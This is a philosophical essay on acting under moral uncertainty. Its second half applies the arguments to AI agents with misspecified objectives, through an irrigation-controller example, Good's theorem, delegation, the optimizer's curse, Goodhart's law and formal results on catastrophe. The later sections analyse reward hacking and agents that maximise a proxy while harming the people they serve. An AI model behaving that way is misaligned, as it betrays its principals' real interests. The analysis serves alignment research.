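The best argument for this view is that we already accept the same reasoning about facts. A post on the Practical Ethics blog points out that you shouldn't speed round a blind corner, even if you probably won't hit anyone, because there is some chance that you will and it would be very bad. The post applies this to killing animals for food, which you might think is probably acceptable but would be seriously wrong if it is wrong at all.

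An alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most probable. Ellis would then use the sealed lorry and ignore a 40 per cent chance of doing something terrible. What the rule recommends also depends on how he counts theories. If he divides the other 60 per cent equally between two theories on which pigs don't matter, each gets 30 per cent, and the theory on which they do matter becomes the most probable. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, gave it up because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

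However, the score of −6 assumes that the family's saving is worth the same under both theories. That is plausible here, because the theories disagree only about whether to count the pigs' welfare as well as humans'. The assumption is harder to make when theories have less in common. Suppose someone can kill one person to save five, and is equally confident in classical utilitarianism and in a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To calculate the expected choiceworthiness of killing, she has to know whether letting four more people die is worse under the first theory than breaking the prohibition is under the second. Neither theory contains the answer, and some philosophers think there isn't one.

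Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. In Ellis's choice, one theory favours the sealed lorry by 10 and the other favours ventilation by 30. If we rescale both gaps to 1, the sealed lorry leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which reverses the verdict. Because the rule rescales the theories separately for each choice, it can lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below an available alternative.

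Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest equalising the variance of each theory's scores across all possible options. This gives theories a more stable influence, but there are infinitely many possible options, and it is unclear how much each should count towards the variance. Other philosophers think that all moral theories share one scale of choiceworthiness, so that uncertainty between theories is just uncertainty about where each act falls on it. Critics doubt that rival theories share a scale, or that all of them have one. A Kantian theory may sort acts into permitted and forbidden, with no measure of how much worse one forbidden act is than another.

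### Ignoring one's own moral doubts

Normative externalism avoids this problem by holding that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about other matters, but not on her moral beliefs or uncertainty. On this view, Ellis ought to choose the ventilated lorry because the pigs' suffering does matter and there is a real risk of heat. If their suffering didn't matter, he would be allowed to use the sealed lorry, however strongly he suspected that it did.

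Weatherson (2014) defends this view with two cases in *Running Risks Morally*. Carla is baking a cake and is almost sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic, so it would be wrong to use it. Martha is almost sure that eating steak is permissible, and she is right. Weatherson says she may eat it, even though she could easily have tofu.

He shows that one simple rule of caution can't explain why Martha should abstain. The rule is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another option certainly isn't. If Martha were sure of this rule, she could infer from her own doubts that eating steak is wrong for her, so she couldn't consistently remain almost sure it is permissible. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli agrees that no such rule works, because such rules ignore how wrong each act might be. Expected choiceworthiness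 takes this into account.

Weatherson's main objection is to the motive Martha would need to refuse the steak. She doesn't value the cow's interests, and by stipulation she doesn't need to, so her only reason to refuse would be a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith called it a fetish to care only about doing right in this abstract sense. Good people rescue a drowning child because they care about the child.

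Sepielli answers that Martha can care about the cow in proportion to how likely she thinks it is that its interests matter, much as someone may drive to a shop without being sure it is open. He also argues that a bad motive wouldn't show the principle to be false, since people can do the right thing for poor reasons. I think these replies defeat the objection, so externalists need another reason to treat Carla and Martha differently.

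In one of Weatherson's examples, Hannah takes her spouse to a restaurant she has every reason to trust, but the food makes her spouse ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, because he sincerely thinks sons should come first. Both do what seems best to them, and both make things worse. When they realise their mistakes, Hannah has no reason to reproach herself, but Hannibal should feel guilty. Weatherson concludes that Hannibal acted wrongly and Hannah didn't. An objective consequentialist would have to say that both acted wrongly, and a fully subjective consequentialist would have to say that neither did.

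Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that if an agent's moral beliefs determined how she ought to act, holding a false moral view would excuse the wrongs she did because of it. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) accepted that someone who puts cyanide in a friend's coffee, believing it to be sugar, may be blameless. But she argued that many people who do wrong are to blame even though they believe they are acting permissibly. Harman (2015) therefore concludes that someone who is in fact morally required to do something should do it, even if she suspects it may be deeply wrong.

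Sepielli replies in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that the relevant probabilities needn't be the agent's own credences. Hannibal's confidence doesn't make it probable that sons deserve more than daughters. Prospectivists likewise say that the driver's certainty that she can't crash doesn't make a crash improbable.

The strength of this reply depends on whether evidence can ever support a false moral theory. *The Best Case for Uncertaintism* (2013) suggests that basic moral truths may be knowable by reasoning alone, so that it is always ideally rational to believe them. The true theory then has a probability of 1, and maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same verdicts as externalism. But those truths may also be far from obvious, in which case it is rational, in a less strict sense, to spread credence over several theories. The two views can then give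 different verdicts, and Hannibal might have some defence if his upbringing had given him serious evidence for his view.

Externalism can recommend an act that the agent is certain is worse than an alternative, a difficulty Podgorski identified in 2020. Suppose a donor is sure that a wise friend has correctly worked out whether animal suffering matters, but doesn't know what the friend concluded. She thinks it 90 per cent likely that it doesn't matter, though in fact it does. One button gives a person a benefit worth 1. Another would prevent animal suffering, which has a value of −100 if it matters, but the button works only if the friend concluded that it doesn't. The donor knows the second button is worthless, because if it works, the suffering doesn't matter. But an externalist who combines the donor's factual probabilities with the true values gives that button an expected value of 0.9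 × 100 = 90, and so recommends pressing it.

An externalist could reply that the donor ought to be certain that animal suffering matters, and therefore certain that the second button won't work. But this changes her beliefs about what her friend concluded, which is a factual question, and externalism was supposed to leave her factual uncertainty unchanged.

### Why the doctor's case does not settle the matter

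In a moral version of Jill's choice, a hospital manager has three ways to allocate beds. The first is slightly unjust. Of the other two, one is perfectly just and one is gravely unjust, but she can't tell which is which because she is undecided between two theories of justice. Many people will feel that she should choose the first, as Jill should prescribe drug A.

But Jill's choice was easy to analyse because cures and death could be compared on a single scale of value, and only the facts were uncertain. The manager's theories may not share a scale. She also cannot assume that she would be excused for a mistake about justice, even though Jill would be excused for a mistake about drugs.

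The answer also depends on which argument for expected value we find convincing. Mason argued that consequentialists care about amounts of goodness, so they shouldn't risk a great loss for a slight gain. That argument takes the correct account of goodness for granted, so someone can accept it and still be an externalist about value. Jackson's demand for a theory that can guide the agent does extend to moral uncertainty, because the manager has to allocate the beds before she has settled what justice requires.

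Weatherson describes an agent who is unsure which of three moral theories is true. If an option has a negative score under one of the theories, it is wrong according to that theory.

| Option | Theory X (0.5) | Theory Y (0.1) | Theory Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| **L** | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| **M** | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

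One philosopher advises the agent to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is K. Another advises her to maximise the expected score, which favours M. (Weatherson gives M an expected score of −2, but his figures imply −1. The ranking of the options is the same either way.) She doesn't know whose advice is correct, so she avoids whatever either of them ranks last and chooses L. But she could doubt that rule too. Weatherson therefore argues that every theory has to impose some standard that an agent may sincerely reject, and that this standard might as well concern what is really valuable.

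Sepielli has answered that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be an improvement even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rival rules converge on a ranking of the options as the agent moves to higher levels of uncertainty. This result would end the regress for agents who meet the assumptions, but it doesn't show that every agent has to meet them.

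Both sides can agree about many doubts over animals. Weatherson accepts that if someone thinks that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and that cows may well have souls, it is immoral for her to eat beef. She is unsure about cows, not about what makes killing wrong. Similarly, if Ellis doubts whether pigs feel the heat as badly as people do, he should count their possible suffering on either view. The views conflict only if he knows how much the pigs would suffer but doubts whether it matters.

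## Does the argument carry over to an agent given a flawed objective?

Ellis, the farmer who gave no weight to his pigs' suffering, could in principle have realised that it mattered. An artificial agent usually gets its values from people, who may have left out something they care about.

The case for maximising expected value can seem to suit such agents better than it suits people. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares act-utilitarianism with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over time. Both the utilitarian and the learning agent judge an act by its effect on some future total, and both have limited knowledge of their surroundings. Computers can also do some of the arithmetic that Feldman thought would be too hard for Jill.

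But the two agents maximise different things. A utilitarian maximises happiness because, according to the theory, happiness is what is good. The other agent maximises reward, a signal that a designer chose, and more reward is better only if she chose well. Roff sees specifying the wrong objective as one of several AI safety problems that match old criticisms of utilitarianism.

### An irrigation controller

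Suppose a farming cooperative installs a controller to decide how to water its fields, and an engineer scores it on crop yield alone. The members want a good harvest, but they also care about the village's drinking water, their neighbours' wells and the houses downstream. Crop yield is the given objective, V, and what the members want overall is true value, U. The coming season will be dry, but on the controller's evidence it is equally likely to be dry or wet.

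The controller has four plans. Plan A floods the fields from the village reservoir. In a dry season this produces the largest harvest but leaves the village without drinking water. In a wet season it waterlogs the crop, though the surplus water replenishes the groundwater. Plan B pumps groundwater, which secures a good harvest in either season but lets salt into the neighbours' wells. Plan C releases water from a small dam. In a dry season this also keeps a stream running for the neighbours, but in a wet season it floods the houses. Plan D runs drip lines from a rainwater tank, which gives a small, dependable harvest and harms nobody.

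| Plan | V if dry (actual) | V if wet | Expected V | U if dry (actual) | U if wet | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: reservoir** | 10 | −10 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| **B: groundwater** | 6 | 6 | 6 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **C: dam** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| **D: drip lines** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Plan A is best by the standard of actual V, plan B by expected V, plan C by actual U and plan D by expected U.

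Objective consequentialists would say that C is right, and subjective consequentialists would say that D is. Both would reject B, which is worse for the members than C or D whether we go by the actual season or by the odds. But the controller chooses B, and in doing so it does exactly what the engineer built it to do.

An agent that maximised expected U would choose D because it didn't know the season, and would get 5 less than the 10 that C would have brought. The controller loses a further 15 because it has the wrong objective.

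Bales's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure doesn't justify the controller's choice, even if U is the criterion and maximising expected V is only the procedure. A good procedure can ignore much of what matters, but it has to do well by the criterion, and this one does worse than choosing at random. A random choice among the four plans has an expected true value of (−25 − 10 − 5 + 5) / 4 = −8.75, compared with −10 for B.

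### The premises of the argument

The argument from non-ideal conditions starts from the premise that agents often have to choose without knowing which option will turn out best. That premise holds for the controller as well as for Jill. Better sensors would reduce the controller's ignorance but not end it, because they can't measure next month's rain.

The argument relied on the verdict that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug although she knows it isn't the best one. A prescribing program with her evidence and the right values ought to do the same. But suppose its designers scored it on how few symptoms the patient reports the following month. John would report some symptoms if he were partially cured, but none if he were completely cured or dead. Both risky drugs therefore get a perfect score whatever happens, and the program maximises expected V by taking an even chance of killing him.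 It isn't obvious that the program ought to do this. The verdict on Jill was convincing because the numbers in her case measured how well John would fare.

The next premise was that if an agent ought to choose an option, that option is right. A flawed objective does not affect this premise. Graham rejects it in Jill's case and could reject it here for the same reasons.

A flawed objective does affect the premise that expected value explains the verdict on Jill. For the controller, "expected value" could mean expected U or expected V, and philosophers' reasons for accepting the premise no longer all support the same reading.

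Mason's reason was that consequentialists care about amounts of goodness. The controller's figures are amounts of crop rather than goodness, so her argument supports maximising expected U. Spencer defended expected value as the best way to pursue actual value. Maximising expected V is the best way for the controller to pursue actual V, but a poor way to pursue actual U.

The argument from the long run now counts against the controller. Plan B leaves the members 10 worse off in every season, wet or dry, so the harm doesn't average out. Over a hundred seasons, they are certain to lose 1,000.

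Only Jackson's requirement that a guide to action be present to the agent's mind seems to favour V, because the controller has access to V but not to U. But Jackson used the correct values even for agents who don't hold them. If we do the same for the controller, we give it an instruction it can't yet follow. Maximising expected V may be the best the controller can do, but that limitation gives us no reason to think B is right.

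The premises therefore support maximising expected U when the agent lacks facts. They support maximising expected V only if the option with the highest expected V also has the highest expected U. This assumption did not need stating in Jill's case, because her calculation already used the right values.

### Free information

An engineer might hope that better information would improve the controller's choices. It usually helps people, and the die player's peek under the cup was worth $1 to her. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes several forerunners of this result, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

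Write e for a possible result of the observation, and E[V(a) | e] for the expected V of act a given that result. Then:

Σ P(e) × maxₐ E[V(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)]

The left side is the expected V of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the expected V of choosing without looking. The inequality holds because the act the agent would have chosen without looking is still available after any result, so the best act given the result has at least as high an expected V. This remains true when we average over the results. Looking has positive value unless one act would be best whatever the agent learned.

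Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out the theorem's conditions. The observation must use no money, time or other resources, must not make the agent miss other opportunities, and must not affect anything that the success of the acts depends on. The agent must update her probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Even then, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation, because an observation can mislead.

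The theorem can fail when one of these conditions is not met. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) collects several examples, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 demonstration that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond.

Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. She can tell where it points only to within one position. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, she gives each bet a one-half chance of winning, so she declines both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed, so she does better not to look. Critics may reply that she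 can always tell what her evidence is and could work out the exact position from it, but Ahmed and Salow think this is far from obvious.

That person loses money even though she values it correctly. The controller can do worse with more information even when all of Good's conditions hold. Suppose a free and perfectly reliable forecast reveals whether the season will be dry or wet. The table shows the plan each kind of agent chooses and that plan's true value.

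| | No forecast | Forecast of dry | Forecast of wet | Average with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises expected U** | D: 5 | C: 10 | D: 5 | 7.5 |
| **Maximises expected V** | B: −10 | A: −50 | B: −10 | −30 |

Because the season will be dry, the forecast takes the agent that maximises U from 5 to 10 in true value, and the agent that maximises V from −10 to −50. The second agent's expected yield still rises from 6 to 8, as the theorem requires. But the proof relies on the new choice being at least as good as the old one after each result, and this fails for true value. In a dry season A yields 10 and B yields 6, but A's true value is 40 lower than B's. Good's theorem uses the same function to choose acts and to score them, so it guarantees nothing about a function that the agent isn't maximising.

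*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) suggests reading a version of the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. The members of the cooperative have no such reason to trust a better-informed controller, because its values differ from theirs. If it reported the forecast honestly and they chose the plan themselves, they would average 7.5. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) states more generally that access to a better-informed agent never makes someone worse off if she stays free to act for herself, but that if she delegates the choice, she has to weigh the agent's information against its different preferences.

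Reflecting on its own values wouldn't reliably help the controller either. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent expects to gain by pausing to refine its values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. However, they measure the gain by the agent's own values, and they assume that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to reach after reflection. The theorem doesn't show that reflection would bring the controller's objective, crop yield, closer to what the members want.

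### When the two objectives agree

The original argument carries over if, in every choice the agent will face, any option with the highest expected V also has the highest expected U, whatever the agent's options and evidence. This condition is certain to hold if V is U on another scale, as cents are to dollars. Mason's investment program also meets it, because she stipulates that its directors care only about profit. V can meet the condition and still be badly wrong about outcomes that never come up. For example, if no pipe connects the controller to the village reservoir, it doesn't matter how V scores draining the reservoir.

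"Every choice" includes choices the agent makes after learning more. Suppose the controller can choose only between A and D. While the season is uncertain, D has the higher expected V (3 to 0) and the higher expected U (5 to −25), so an engineer who tested the controller under these conditions would find nothing wrong. After a forecast of a dry season, D is still better for the members, but A now scores higher on V, by 10 to 3.

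Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about delegation in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They consider someone who doesn't know an agent's beliefs and values for certain. Given some assumptions about the available acts, she should be willing to let the agent make whatever decision she faces only if learning its beliefs and values would bring her to share its preferences between acts.

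Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires less agreement, because the agent only has to do better on average than Alice would. In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice would open it, for an expected gain of 2. Bob learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he valued the contents as Alice does, letting him decide would raise her expected gain to about 2.33. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. Delegating would reduce her expected gain to about 1.92, so she should choose for herself.

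In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob again rules out one value. He ranks sums of money as Alice does, but measures the size of each gain or loss by its square root. Letting him decide brings her about $23 on average, compared with nothing if she leaves the box shut. (Herrmann and colleagues say she should delegate even if Bob charges $50, but she would then lose money on average, even if she paid only when he opened the box.)

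The irrigation example likewise shows only that better information can do harm when an agent has a flawed objective, not that it usually will. A forecast of a dry season makes the controller switch from B to A, which hurts the members only because A is worth less to them than −10. If the village had a second reservoir and A were worth −5, the same forecast would help them, even though V would still leave out the drinking water. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical results on how often maximising a flawed objective ends badly.

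### Has the controller made a mistake?

The controller was told only to maximise yield, and it chose the plan with the highest expected yield. In what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, designers specify an objective and the machine optimises its behaviour to achieve it. On this model, a machine is intelligent if it succeeds at whatever objective it is given, so the controller made no mistake. Russell rejects the model as a guide to design because people can't state their objectives precisely enough. He thinks machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

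Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think that Russell should have gone further. On his view, a machine would still be intelligent if it efficiently provided something pointless that people wanted. Wright and Sparks hold that a machine, however skilled, isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do, so it has to assess ends as well as means.

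Defenders of the standard model can reply that we need a word for skill at achieving ends, whether or not the ends are good. A program that wins every game of chess hasn't made a mistake, even if chess is a waste of time. Calling the controller unintelligent could also obscure why it is dangerous, since a less capable one might never have found the plan that drains the reservoir. Defenders can add that the engineer did make a mistake by scoring only yield.

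Ordinary judgements seem to depend on what the agent can recognise. If someone sets a thermostat to 35 degrees, the thermostat makes no mistake in overheating the room. But if a human farm manager drains the village reservoir to earn a bonus for yield, he can't excuse himself by saying that his contract didn't mention the village, because he could see that people need water. A controller that measures only soil and crops is like the thermostat. A controller that predicts that the village will run dry, but gives the prediction no weight, is harder to judge. Wright and Sparks would presumably call this a failure of reason. A defender of the standard model would say that the controller has extra information but no goal to which it is relevant.

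It may help to separate being irrational from failing in a role. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats value alignment as a principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts for another but has different aims and better information. In one of his examples, a mechanic profits from unnecessary work on a customer's car. The mechanic may be pursuing his own interests with perfect efficiency, but he fails the customer. Similarly, we can say that the controller fails the cooperative without deciding whether it is irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the mechanic puts his own interests ahead of a job he agreed to do, whereas the controller agreed to nothing and was given its objective by the cooperative's own engineer.

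Wright and Sparks's proposal also leaves designers with a version of the original problem. To build a machine that responds to good reasons, they need an account of which reasons are good, or a way for the machine to learn this, and they could get either wrong. A controller that wrongly concluded that the villagers had no claim to the water would still drain the reservoir. Wright and Sparks agree with Russell that machines should be uncertain about our ends, and think their own view would better explain what kind of uncertainty is needed.

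### Misspecification as failed expectations

So far, a flawed objective has meant one that fails to match true value. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, define misspecification without assuming that the user has a true objective. On their account, a user starts with expectations about what the agent will do, such as reaching one place and staying out of another. She then chooses a reward function that would meet those expectations if her beliefs about the agent and its surroundings were correct. It is misspecified if the agent could maximise it in its real surroundings and still violate one of her expectations.

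Formally, each expectation constrains how often the agent visits some set of states, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the nursery" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the charging station" requires a frequency above zero.

A user can therefore supply a bad objective while knowing what she wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine an agent that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it, so she chooses a reward that makes the agent press the wrong one. Any reward that made it press the correct switch would look like a mistake to her. They use this case to prove that no reward function may both satisfy the user and work in practice. They conclude that we can't then speak of a single "true" reward.

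The example depends on what can be rewarded. The agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn reward only for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, that reward would look right to her and also lead the agent to the correct switch. Her error is factual, and she could keep it out of the objective by rewarding the outcome she wants.

The account does help explain how sensible people come to write incomplete objectives. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that users may ignore states they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The cooperative's members may have believed the controller could use only the drip lines. If so, scoring it on yield would have seemed harmless, because they thought nothing it could do would affect the reservoir.

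If the controller really controlled only the drip lines, yield would not be misspecified on this account, even though it leaves out most of what the members care about. Whether an objective is misspecified would then depend on the choices the agent will actually face, as does whether the argument for expected value carries over.

But an agent can meet people's expectations without doing what is best by their own values. Suppose the members expect the controller never to open the dam, because they believe any release will flood the houses. If the controller knows the season will be dry, plan C would be best for the members even though it would violate this expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan want the agent to satisfy the user's expectations whenever it can, so their controller would leave the dam shut.

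## What happens as a flawed objective is maximised harder?

The irrigation controller had only four plans to compare. A more capable agent could search through thousands and predict the results of each more accurately. If its objective is flawed, the extra search might find plans that people like better, or plans that only score higher on the objective.

### Disappointment with the right objective

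Searching through more options can mislead even an agent with the right values, because its estimates of expected value contain errors. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of her ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average, so if she chooses that option, she will expect about 1.54 and get 0. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who always chooses the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if none of the estimates is biased.

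The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large as the best option's. This difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

With two options of equal value the average disappointment is 0.56, and with three it is 0.85. It shrinks when the options differ more in value, because the analyst then usually picks the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), published after a reader reported an error, gives a figure of 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1.

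When all ten options are worth 0, the analyst is disappointed but loses nothing by her choice, because no other option was better. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the disappointment is to combine each estimate with what she believed beforehand. If she expected the true values to follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her errors follow the same curve, she should halve every estimate. That doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can change when some estimates are more accurate than others. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 falls to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 falls only to 0.8.

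Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the analyst is supposed to get these prior probabilities. This practical difficulty doesn't undermine prospectivism, because the corrected figures, rather than the raw estimates, are the expected values that the analyst's evidence supports.

More accurate estimates also help. If the analyst halves the standard deviation of her errors, her average disappointment over ten equal options falls from 1.54 to 0.77. But better estimates don't fix a misspecified objective, because an agent can get exactly the V it expected while U turns out badly.

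### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). AI researchers use the related term "reward hacking". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition, under which an agent hacks a reward when optimising it lowers expected performance on the true reward.

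A small model shows how a measure can work well at first and then fail. Suppose an agent examines some options at random and takes the one with the highest V. For ordinary options, U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V equals U. One option in a thousand has a loophole that gives it a V of 100 and a U of −20.

| Options examined | Chance of finding a loophole | Expected V | Expected U |
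|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| **10** | 1.0% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| **100** | 9.5% | 11.8 | 0.4 |
| **1,000** | 63% | 64.4 | −11.5 |

V is exactly correct for 999 of every 1,000 options. An engineer who let the agent examine ten options would nearly always see good results and might reasonably decide to let it examine more.

Not every error in V has this effect. Suppose V equals U plus an unrelated error, and U and the error follow the same bell curve. An option with a V of 10 then has an expected U of 5, and one with a V of 20 has an expected U of 10, so choosing options with higher V still raises expected U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results on how this depends on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. As the error's tail becomes heavier than that of U, a high V becomes weaker evidence of a high U. With heavy enough tails, further optimisation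 lowers U. The loopholes in the table are an extreme case because they are rare but enormous errors.

A small error can also do great harm. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. In a version with numbers added for illustration, the agent waits about 1,000 steps in a resting state before it reaches a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1. It can then move on to a goal, where it receives a reward of 100, before returning to the resting state. This circuit earns an average reward of about 0.1 per step.

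Now suppose the designer, who knows that the stepping stone leads to the goal, rewards the agent with 5 for being there. The agent stays on the stepping stone because that earns 5 per step in V, compared with about 0.1 for going round. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. The designer has rewarded the stepping stone as if it were the goal. Van Roy mentions a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between short stretches of play. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top.

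### Objectives that leave things out

Loopholes depend on the particular objective, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about a whole class of objectives, those that omit some of what people value. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, and U rises with every one of them. A robot maximises V, which depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

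Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so V counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

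| | Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| **Part of the way** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **When V is highest** | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does some good, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. After the middle row, each further gain in V does more harm than good.

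Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any diversity were left, the robot could trade some of it for revenue and raise V. Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these assumptions, maximising any such V eventually takes U below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot maximises V.

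Several assumptions produce this conclusion. The robot has to keep going until V is as high as it can be, and in the example people would be better off if it stopped part of the way. The omitted attribute must also have a very low floor. In the table U falls only to 14.1, because nothing goes below zero. (Letting diversity go below zero wouldn't free any more resources under the squared formula, so the example fits the theorem only while the attributes are positive.)

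The assumption about resources is perhaps the most doubtful. It implies that lowering an omitted attribute always makes room for more of the others. But if the community becomes miserable, users may leave, and advertising revenue would fall. Maximising revenue alone would then protect well-being to some extent.

The theorem also applies only to objectives that leave out an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reports Neth's suggestion that researchers also study objectives that depend on everything people value, but in too simple a way. The investment program that counts a yen as a dollar has such an objective.

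### How much must the designer tell the agent?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about U an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They don't assume any particular kind of flaw in the objective. Their agent knows the probability of every outcome under every policy it could follow, and it picks the policy with the highest expected V. Any harm it does beyond bad luck therefore comes from its objective. The designer, however, has to choose V in advance, without knowing what the environment will make possible. V and U score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about, and U lies between −1 and 1.

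Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of U. Such a policy will probably achieve nothing, good or bad. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. They call the best average U that such a policy can achieve the "contemporary value", because it resembles the designer's position before any AI is at work. The second baseline is a highly capable agent that maximises an objective unrelated to U, and might rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. The best average U that such an agent can achieve is the "primordial value", which they expect to be much lower. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its average U falls below a chosen threshold between the two values.

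Their first theorem gives the minimum information that V must contain about U if the agent is to reach the threshold:

I(U; V) ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b)

Here I(U; V) is the mutual information between U and V, which counts in bits how much V reveals about U. The threshold is t, and b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the U achieved in that case. To find p, take an outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to succeed if it tried to produce it, averaging over possible environments. The highest such probability for any outcome is p, the attainability. The last factor measures how far performance at the threshold is from the uninformed baseline:

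D(t ‖ b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits. If V contains less information than this about U, the agent's average performance is catastrophic.

A simplified case shows where the number comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a U of 1, or unsafe, with a U of 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups. The environment will make just one group attainable, and the agent will produce the outcome in it with the highest V. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so to reach an average U of 0.5 she has to give a safe outcome the highest V in about half the groups. That takes about 2.33 bits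 for each of the million groups, even though only one will be attainable.

The bound of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel, and AI companies train their models on far more. But if the designer conveys U by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit, so she would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. An objective that meets the bound may also still be unsafe, because the bound is only a minimum.

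The attainability affects the requirement much more than the baseline does. Reducing the baseline term from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the requirement only to about 4 million bits, while reducing the attainability to one in a trillion raises it to 2.3 trillion. Marklund and colleagues have low attainability in mind. Their example is a coding agent that looks after the software for an electricity grid. An outcome is a complete record of the prompts, data and logs the agent will encounter. Such a record might take terabytes to describe, and any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

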